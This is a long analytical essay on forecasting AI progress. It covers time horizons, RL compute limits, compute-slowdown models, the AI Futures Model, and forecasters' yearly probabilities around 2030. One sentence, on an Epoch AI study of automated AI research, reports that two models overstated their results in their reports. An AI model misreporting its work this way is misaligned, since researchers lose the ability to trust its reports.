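*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human completion time rises. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may have come from models moving through this easier range, but the growth since March 2025 can't be explained this way because the best models had already passed it.

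### Reliability and messy work

Horizons are much shorter at 80% reliability. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's horizon drops from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes at this higher standard. But the 80% horizon has also grown quickly. Todd put it at about three hours for the best models in September 2026, roughly seven times GPT-5's figure 13 months earlier, or one doubling every four and a half months. METR also finds similar trends at the two success rates.

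Messy work is a bigger problem for the test. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and RL works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress could have slowed on other kinds of work without affecting METR's main trend. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. METR's human testers also start with little background, like new hires.

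METR's November report included some tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a large gap in ability, but there are no comparable results from earlier years to show whether it is growing.

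Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark projections and real work is growing. He compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the best models in September, he projected a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

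The size of Naam's gap depends on the projection used, and the ratio falls from 133 to about 15 with Todd's three hours instead of 26.7 hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible as given. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the others to reach an 80% success rate overall. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, but it is the best public sign of a slowdown, and it comes from work that resembles a real job more closely than benchmarks do.

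### Epoch AI's index and its test for acceleration

Benchmarks are often too easy or too hard to compare models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tests together. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

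$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Not every model has to take every test, because benchmarks that two models share link their scores.

Epoch AI dated a speed-up in the best ECI score to April 2024, and time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then tested for acceleration on four capability measures. It fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

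This links the faster pace to the period when labs began scaling up RL. It is weaker evidence about what happens when RL compute stops growing faster than the budget, because labs could have kept the new method's benefits and improved it in other ways.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure acceleration this way. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but a ten-point gain may mean a small improvement on one part of a scale and a huge one on another. The flat stretch that Fithian found is an example. The same doubt applies to the absence of a slowdown, since a steady line on a chart doesn't prove that ability is rising steadily. The case is stronger when measures built in different ways agree, as the time horizon and ECI mostly do, though both rely mainly on tasks with clear answers.

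### What could have kept progress fast

Larger pretraining runs could have made up for slower growth in RL compute. The release of Mythos, a bigger Claude model than the earlier Opus line, offers some support for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-off jump with Mythos and no other change in pace, but that the company's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same data and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits well. A bigger model may therefore explain part of the gain, but not all.

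Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, that better algorithms had driven most capability gains in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, a level the industry's largest training runs had passed by May 2025. Outside estimates of these models' compute have usually been too high.

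Kaplan's figure also limits how much RL compute can have grown in those models. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in total can't have used more than about 170 times the RL compute of DeepSeek's R1. A lab starting at R1's level and growing RL compute tenfold every four months would reach that limit in nine months. If Anthropic was near R1's level in January 2025, RL compute in these models had to stop growing at that pace by about October 2025. This is an inference based on a guess about Anthropic's starting point. But an outside assessment found that the company's progress started to speed up in October 2025.

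#### AI helping with AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is a demanding comparison, because the earlier period includes the fastest growth in RL compute.

The estimate is very uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and that it guessed AI's help with research was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. They calculate that this help made progress about 1.7 times faster, which leaves a factor of about 1.15 for everything else, such as more computing power and staff. On these numbers, progress without AI's help would still be slightly faster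 than before. If AI's help actually made progress 2.5 times faster, however, progress without it would have slowed to 80% of the earlier pace.

METR had access to internal figures that would help settle this, including Anthropic's metrics on pretraining and RL and the training compute it used for each. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

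Other evidence suggests that AI speeds up the routine parts of research more than the discovery of new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

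OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. AI can still speed up a lab a great deal by writing code, running experiments and monitoring training runs. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in 2026 that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The effect on overall progress should be smaller, because engineers still wait for experiments to finish. METR's later and larger estimate therefore implies either rapid improvement during 2026 or benefits well beyond engineering.

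If the research explanation is right, RL gains could be running out while AI finds other improvements fast enough to replace them. But the Epoch AI result makes it risky to assume that AI can keep finding them if progress comes to depend on new training methods.

#### A slowdown that has not shown up yet

Labs plan and train models months before releasing them. If RL passed half of a lab's training budget only in mid-2026, few of its public models would reflect the change by November. The lab could also have kept raising RL's share for a while after that point.

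The lag explanation is more plausible for labs that reached the limit late. Ord estimates that RL's yearly contribution should fall by about four-fifths once a lab reaches the limit. A lab that reached it in late 2025 should have shown signs of such a large drop by November 2026, unless something else made up for it. Results from 2027 will be a much better test.

### How much room is left in the training runs

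Kaplan's statement suggests that labs can still increase RL compute a great deal without new data centres. Suppose a site has 450,000 Blackwell chips, about as many as are planned at Abilene, and each can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At 30% of their top speed, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, 26 times the 10^26 operations that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below.

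If RL took half of a 10^26 run and the lab gave it all the extra compute, RL compute could rise about 50-fold. That equals almost three years of growth at fourfold a year, and by Ord's slope it would add about 25 points on a test like AIME. A lab could therefore have the compute to scale RL further even when RL already fills most of a training budget, so estimates of how long RL can keep scaling may be too short if they rely only on that share. This is an inference from hardware, and no lab has said it plans such a run.

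Such a run would take chips away from experiments and customers, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better algorithms produce most of the gains, running fewer experiments could slow progress overall. A lab that could make its runs much larger but doesn't may expect to gain more from experiments.

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate Todd uses. At that rate, a lab could keep making much better models without larger training runs, even if compute growth slowed. But all of the recent algorithmic progress happened while labs' total compute was growing quickly, so it may have depended on labs running more and more experiments.

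### Why the record says little about 2028 to 2030

Capability trends give no direct evidence about progress after a compute slowdown. Time horizons rose steadily while labs multiplied their compute, which never grew as slowly as 1.5-fold a year. The constant doubling time therefore doesn't show that progress would continue at the same rate if compute grew more slowly.

Fitting a different curve wouldn't solve this. METR considered a logistic curve but rejected it because METR had seen no sign of slowing. But as with the RL curves, it is hard to tell from the early part of a logistic curve where the ceiling might be, so the good fit of an exponential is weak evidence that the trend will hold for another three years.

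The date when AI reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, depends heavily on the pace of doubling. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, that horizon is 6.2 doublings away. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach it around September 2028, before most projected dates for a severe slowdown in compute growth. At the pre-2024 pace of one every seven months, AI would reach it in mid-2030. Even that date could be too early, because compute would probably be growing much more slowly during the last few doublings.

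## Models that turn slower compute growth into later arrival dates

Two models can show what happens when compute growth slows, which a trend line drawn against the calendar can't. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, conclude that growth in time horizons slows in direct proportion to growth in compute. In the AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI takes over a growing share of the research, which can make up for some of the lost compute growth. The two models differ mostly in how far research labour can replace compute.

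### A model in which compute drives everything

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC) \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so AC is effective compute. In the first equation, the horizon is some function of effective compute. In the second, E is the compute a lab spends on experiments, λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

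Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The growth rate therefore settles where the two keep pace. Writing g for a growth rate (the yearly change in the natural logarithm), this gives

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Now let γ be the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. If labs keep the same split between training and experiments, both grow at the rate of total research and development compute, g_K, and the horizon grows at

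$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_K$$

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly steady rates. Under the formula, this is possible only if γ stayed constant. If γ remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. These rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving fourfold growth gives twofold growth.

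Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, a tenfold rise in compute makes the horizon about 7.7 times longer. Slightly more than half of the effect comes from larger training runs, and the rest comes from the better algorithms that more experiments produce.

### The check on two model families

Any two series that grow exponentially will look proportional, so the historical record alone can't show that compute caused AI progress. A comment on the AI Futures Project's post raises the same problem with computer chips. The commenter found that time predicted chip progress slightly better than cumulative investment did, and suggested that AI forecasters might do best to extend the straight-line trend over time. A reply cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time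 did. The difference was small because production of most of them had also grown exponentially.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained in much the same way with different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for every family.

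They mostly inferred the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The line levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. The ratio of text to model size therefore varied, and that ratio affects how efficiently training uses compute. Replacing actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good model raised R² to 0.949.

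The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but the authors don't consider it decisive, because it comes from only two model families and some levelling off remains. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Neither family consists of reasoning models trained with large amounts of RLVR, so the check provides little evidence about compute spent on RL. The same slope also implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

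### Why harder milestones slip further

To get dates from the formula, Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute. They reconstructed OpenAI's past R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. For the years after 2030, they held growth at the 2029–2030 rate.

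| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
| --- | --- |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50%, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the part of the journey that comes after it. Suppose growth slows at time T_s from g₁ to g₂, and the old trend would have reached a milestone at a later time T. Then

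$$\text{delay} = (T-T_s)\left(\frac{g_1}{g_2}-1\right)$$

If compute growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was due one year after the slowdown began comes two years late, and one that was due four years after comes eight years late. Milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown aren't delayed.

This explains most of the gap between the two reliability levels. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings behind its 50% horizon, or 17 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. At a third of that pace, the same progress takes almost three years longer, which is close to the difference between the four-year and seven-year delays.

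The same formula turns uncertainty about how capable AI must be into a front-loaded forecast. Suppose growth falls to a third of its earlier rate in 2028, and a forecaster is unsure whether AGI needs a horizon that the old trend would reach in 2027 or one that it would reach in 2032. The first date stays at 2027, but the second moves to 2040. The gap between them grows from five years to thirteen, so the probability between them is spread over more years.

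### How the forecast has fared

One year later, both the trend and the slowdown forecast look too slow. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months would give about 10 hours by November 2026. METR reported 27 hours, though on a different set of tasks.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 more doublings. At one doubling every 4.2 months, AI would complete tasks of that length with 50% reliability around October 2027, compared with 2029 on the old trend and 2033 with the slowdown. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four and a half months, it would reach a month in late 2028. Both milestones would then arrive before OpenAI's projected slowdown could delay them much.

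This casts doubt on the assumed ratio between compute growth and horizon growth. In the data up to 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate, so horizon growth of seven- to tenfold a year should have required about the same growth in compute. OpenAI's compute has grown only about fourfold a year, so each increase in compute must have come with a larger gain in horizon than before. None of this refutes the claim that a compute slowdown would slow progress proportionally, since labs' compute is still growing fast.

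RL, better training data or AI's help with research could be responsible for the extra gain. If the gain is temporary, growth could return to its old relationship with compute just as compute growth slows. Early milestones would still come sooner than Whitfill and colleagues forecast, but later ones could again be delayed for a long time.

### What research labour changes

The model's most disputable assumption is that algorithmic progress is limited only by compute, never by researchers, whether human or AI. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without needing more compute. The paper limits its forecast to the period before such a process starts, if it ever does.

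They also worked out what happens if human researchers count. With a labour share a, the growth rate of algorithms becomes

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\big[(1-a)\,g_E + a\,g_L\big]$$

where g_L is the growth rate of research labour. They used a labour share of 0.67, which comes from an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If a compute slowdown also slows hiring, as seems plausible when the same investors pay for both, even this small difference disappears.

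But AI labour could grow much faster than a company's staff. The next table uses the formula to show what happens when compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, with and without a hypothetical tenfold annual rise in research labour. The last column uses a labour share of 0.25, from the middle of the range in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

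| Growth in compute | Growth in research labour | Horizon growth, labour share 0.67 | Horizon growth, labour share 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 1.6× | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5× | 1.6× | 39% | 32% |
| 1.5× | 10× | 94% | 50% |

AI labour almost cancels the compute slowdown if the labour share is the higher value, but with the lower value the horizon still grows only half as fast as before. Nobody knows which share is more realistic once AI does most of the work, because labs have so far added researchers and compute together. AI labour would also have to keep growing tenfold every year, because the boost to algorithms from a single tenfold increase fades as ideas get harder to find.

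### How the AI Futures Model works

In the AI Futures Model, AI labour depends on how capable AI already is. Effective compute is again training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S). As effective compute rises, the share of a lab's coding tasks that AI can do grows along an S-shaped curve. The lab spreads its human coders and the compute it sets aside for AI coders across all its coding tasks. These tasks only weakly substitute for one another, so the ones AI can't do yet hold back the rest.

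Coding labour L then combines with experiment compute C_x to determine how many useful experiments the lab completes:

$$X = \left(\alpha\,\tilde C_x^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde L^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho<0$$

The tildes mark diminishing returns. For example, doubling the number of coders working in parallel counts as only about 1.4 times as much labour, because some steps have to wait for others. A negative ρ means labour and compute are complements, so experiment compute caps X no matter how many coders there are.

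Multiplying X by research taste T, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives total research effort. Software efficiency then improves according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = T X\,S^{1-\beta}$$

which has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and eventually improves its research taste too. In most of the model's runs, software contributes more of the progress towards AGI than extra training compute does.

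#### Slowing inputs

The modellers enter the lab's compute and human workforce as yearly inputs, with growth in both slowing over time. Kwa approximates compute as growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and 2-fold in 2030, with the growth rate then falling steadily to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. In his version, the human workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year.

Compute growth slows much less on Kwa's path than in most of the projections for the early 2030s. On his path, compute grows about 28-fold in the five years from 2030, compared with 9-fold at a rate of 1.55-fold a year. The AI Futures Project did not update its input series between December 2025 and August 2026, and one of the modellers said in August that he had become more optimistic about AI investment since December.

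With median settings, the AI Futures Project's previous model, built for the scenario *AI 2027*, produced a superhuman coder in January 2027. Its new model gave December 2031. The modellers attribute about one year of the difference to slower growth in compute and staff, and another to counting experiment compute as an input, which the previous model did not do. About two more years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

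### Three ways to place the milestone

Another input to the model is the amount of effective compute the Automated Coder requires. In December 2025 the modellers estimated this from METR's time horizon. They first simulated a history in which only humans did AI research, to convert the trend over time into a trend over effective compute. They then extended that trend until it reached the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need.

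Both steps involve a lot of guesswork. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, set the requirement at about 125 years of human work, which other readers thought far too high. The modellers also had to decide whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. According to METR, this choice alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa left time horizons out of his own version for this reason.

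In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other anchors and averaged the results, giving the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. The project extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help. In a simple version with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, uplift is 2 and has to reach 20, so uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months, until about May 2028.

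Uplift gives a narrower range of dates than the time horizon, but estimates of its current level vary widely. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the simple forecast to about May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

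The third anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the modellers extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect once an Automated Coder exists. Slower capability progress therefore means slower revenue growth. If the index rose 5 points a year instead of 15, the next tenfold increase in revenue would take three years.

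All three anchors give a required level of effective compute. If compute grows more slowly, labs take longer to reach that level, but the level itself doesn't change.

### When automation can outrun the slowdown

Kwa's simplified model makes the race easier to follow. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks and does them almost instantly, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, and research labour grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). It doubles when AI does half the tasks and grows 100-fold when AI does 99%. The fraction follows an S-curve:

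$$f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E_{50}]\big)$$

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how much further progress each increase in effective compute brings. Kwa is very unsure about v. His range implies that raising automation from 50% to 73% takes anywhere from a 4.5-fold to a 67-fold increase in effective compute.

| Rise in effective compute from 50% to 73% automation | From 50% to 99% | Time needed at 13-fold growth a year |
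| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5× | About 1,000× | 2.7 years |
| 67× | About 240 million× | 7.5 years |

The last column uses Kwa's starting growth rates, fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, and leaves out both the compute slowdown and the speed-up from automation. In the first case, a lab that had automated half its research in January 2026 would reach 99% in autumn 2028, before compute growth slows. In the second case, it would still need more than three years of progress at the start of 2030. Slower compute growth and hiring would make that progress take longer, and the largest gains from automation would not yet have come to offset the delay.

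Across Kwa's runs, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless governments or labs deliberately slow progress or progress hits a wall. He defines a wall as growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, with no architectural breakthrough and nothing new that labs find worth spending resources on. His conclusion doesn't contradict forecasters who expect AGI "by 2030 or much later", because they have almost exactly that case in mind.

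Kwa's 2032 median also depends on the mild compute slowdown he assumed. With his settings, a 100-fold increase in research labour multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5, and he notes that compute growth contributes more to research output than labour growth. The model is therefore weak evidence that automation could overcome a sharp fall in compute growth. He couldn't test it on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

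The full AI Futures Model allows an even wider range of outcomes. Its 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research is 2 to 201 times. At the low end, labs soon have more coding labour than their experiments can use, and progress again depends on compute. At the high end, automated coding can keep progress fast for years after compute growth slows.

Research taste matters more once AI does all the coding. If doubling effective compute improves AI's taste enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without additional compute. This happened in 38% of runs with Lifland's settings. With his median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so the lab still needs more compute or coding labour to keep up its pace. In later simulations, cutting a lab's R&D compute to a tenth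 made progress in the median run about six times slower.

When the Automated Coder arrives later in the model, superintelligence also takes longer to follow. In one test, a modeller changed a setting so that the coder arrived in January 2040, and superintelligence followed just over four years later. Delaying the coder to the same date with a different setting gave nearly the same gap. With settings that made the coder arrive earlier, the gap was 2.7 years. The modeller thought the main reason was that compute and staff grow more slowly in the 2040s, although other parts of the model contribute.

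The model's forecasts therefore have a long right tail. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that evidence for later arrival could make its forecasters less certain, because compute and human labour grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the same uncertainty over more years. So far, new evidence has instead led to earlier forecasts. Three months after the model came out, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier.

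### How quickly progress follows compute down

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. They justify this by noting that, at compute's current growth rate, algorithmic progress settles into its new rate with a half-life of months. They expect the half-life to be only slightly longer in a slowdown.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected a much longer lag. He guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half. It is unclear from the copy of the thread who wrote the comment, but Greenblatt gives the same lag in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) and refers there to his earlier discussion of it.

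He gives three practical reasons. Labs need time to learn how to run much bigger training runs and to find data for them, so they are still learning to use their newest compute when growth slows. Researchers can also keep finding improvements for a while with the same amount of experiment compute. Companies that stop expanding can put more effort into using their existing staff and chips well.

The equation for algorithms can produce either answer. If experiment compute stops growing, the rate of algorithmic progress halves after 1/(βg_A) years. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and β is between 0.3 and 1, as Kwa assumes, that takes 10 months to 2.7 years. Greenblatt's guess is near the longer end, before counting any delay in training.

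The half-life in Whitfill and colleagues' argument also grows when compute slows, because it is inversely proportional to the growth rate of compute. If annual growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold, the half-life would become 3.4 times longer, and a lag of eight months would grow to more than two years. Ignoring the lag is therefore hardest to justify during the slowdown they want to forecast.

The table below shows how the lag affects the yearly probability in the earlier worked example, in the case where RL gains have ended by January 2027 and compute growth slows in 2030. In the middle row, training compute growth slows at once but algorithmic progress slows gradually. Its rate would take two and a half years to halve if inputs stopped growing. In the bottom row, the whole slowdown comes two years later.

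| Response to the compute slowdown | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | Total, 2030–2034 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 16 points |
| Algorithms slow gradually | 8 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 22 points |
| Everything slows two years later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 26 points |

The total probability of arrival before 2030 is 24% in every row. A lag moves 6 to 10 percentage points from later years to the early 2030s. With a two-year lag, the forecast becomes "by 2032 or much later". With a gradual decline in algorithmic progress, the yearly probability still drops by about a third in 2030, then falls slowly for a decade or more instead of levelling off immediately.

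The AI Futures Model includes some of this lag because it uses the same kind of equation for software. Since August it has also simulated the leading model's training run, so a better algorithm improves only the training done after its discovery. Slower growth in training compute therefore also delays the benefit from new algorithms.

### No separate setting for the end of the RL runway

Neither model can represent RL gains that are unusually fast until a certain date and ordinary afterwards. The closest substitute in Whitfill and colleagues' model is the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth. A forecaster who thinks RL has temporarily raised that ratio could use a lower value, but the formula applies the same value to all future years.

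A reader raised the problem in a comment on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post. The reader pointed out that capabilities had sped up at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much, and suggested that the early growth of methods such as RL had temporarily sped up progress. One of the modellers replied that their uncertainty about the horizon's current doubling time basically covered this. His own median was 5.5 months, a slower pace than the recent trend.

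Kokotajlo agreed that RL was a plausible cause of the faster trend since 2024, but in the same post he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average as RL came to make up most of training compute. The present doubling time can shift the model's dates by several years. With his other settings and a purely exponential horizon trend, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034, or in 2030 with the roughly four-month doubling time of the RL era. The doubling time of coding uplift has a similar effect in the August version, because the modellers also set it from recent progress.

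A single doubling time poorly approximates a forecast in which RL gains run out, though. Suppose the horizon starts at 27 hours in late November 2026, doubles every 3.6 months until RL gains run out at the end of 2027, and doubles every seven months after that. A steady doubling time of 5.3 months would produce the same horizon at the end of 2029. But it would give a horizon of about 150 hours instead of 330 at the end of 2027, and considerably faster growth in 2028 and 2029.

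Averaging in this way moves progress from the years before the runway ends to the years after. A forecaster who expects the runway to end and models this with a slower doubling time will therefore assign less probability to early arrival than they actually believe is right.

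## What forecasters' own probabilities imply before and after 2030

Few forecasters publish a chance of arrival for every year, but readers can work out the average yearly chance between any two dates that have probabilities. In his October 2026 update for 80,000 Hours, Todd put very roughly 40% on a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. He put 30% on a medium scenario, in which AI hasn't had these effects by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but labs are close enough to reach that point before 2036. The other 30% includes a long scenario, in which AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but can't do long, ill-defined work, and the world looks fairly normal for decades.

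If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, there is a 60% chance that AI has not arrived by then, and a 30% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2035. That halving over six years implies about an 11% chance of arrival each year, given that AI has not already arrived. The same calculation gives about 15% a year for the period before 2030.

The table does this for three more forecasts. Brendan Halstead, a modeller at the AI Futures Project, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Nesov gave AGI a 30% chance by about 2030 and another 50% by 2045. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast, published with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, put the Automated Coder's median arrival in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. Each earlier period starts in the month of the forecast, and the conditional chance is assumed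 to be constant within each period.

| Forecast | Milestone | Earlier period | Later period | Yearly probability, in points | Conditional yearly chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Todd, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 40% by the end of 2029 | 30% in 2030–2035 | 12, then 5 | 15%, then 11% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | 20% by January 2035 | 18, then 4 | 24%, then 13% |
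| Nesov, August 2025 | AGI | 30% by the end of 2029 | 50% in 2030–2044 | 7, then 3 | 8%, then 8% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2032 | 40% from then to 2085 | 8, then 0.8 | 10%, then 3% |

The yearly probability falls by at least half in every row. The conditional chance falls by about a quarter for Todd, almost half for Halstead and 70% for Lifland, but doesn't fall for Nesov. None of the three forecasts that can be split at 2030 drops as steeply as the worked example, where the conditional chance fell from 16% to 5% in a single year.

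The probabilities in different rows aren't comparable. An Automated Coder should arrive before AGI, and Halstead's forecast assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Todd leaves out a major pause, while Nesov puts the last 20% after 2045 partly because one might happen.

### Why the conditional chance falls in some forecasts

Nesov's yearly chance of AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, stays flat at 8% even though he expected compute growth to slow more sharply than most people do. He gave 30% to the two OOMs of compute he expected by about 2030 and 50% to the three he expected over the following fifteen years. That is close to an equal share for each OOM, at 15 percentage points before 2030 and 17 after. As OOMs pass without AGI, the conditional chance for each new one doubles from 16% to 34%, which almost exactly offsets the slowdown from about 0.45 OOMs a year to 0.2.

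The flat average hides a small peak in 2028 and 2029. Nesov put only 10 of the first 30 percentage points before 2028. This implies that the chance of AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 4% through 2027, 12% in 2028 and 2029, and 8% after that.

The size of the drop in Todd's conditional chance depends on how one reads his scenarios. If "by 2029" means the start of that year, the chance falls from 20% to 9%, much more than in the table. Todd warns that his probabilities can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Moving ten points from the fast scenario to the medium one would reverse the result, and the conditional chance would rise from 10% before 2030 to 13% after. His numbers fit his claim that the annual probability falls substantially only if he means the unconditional probability for each year.

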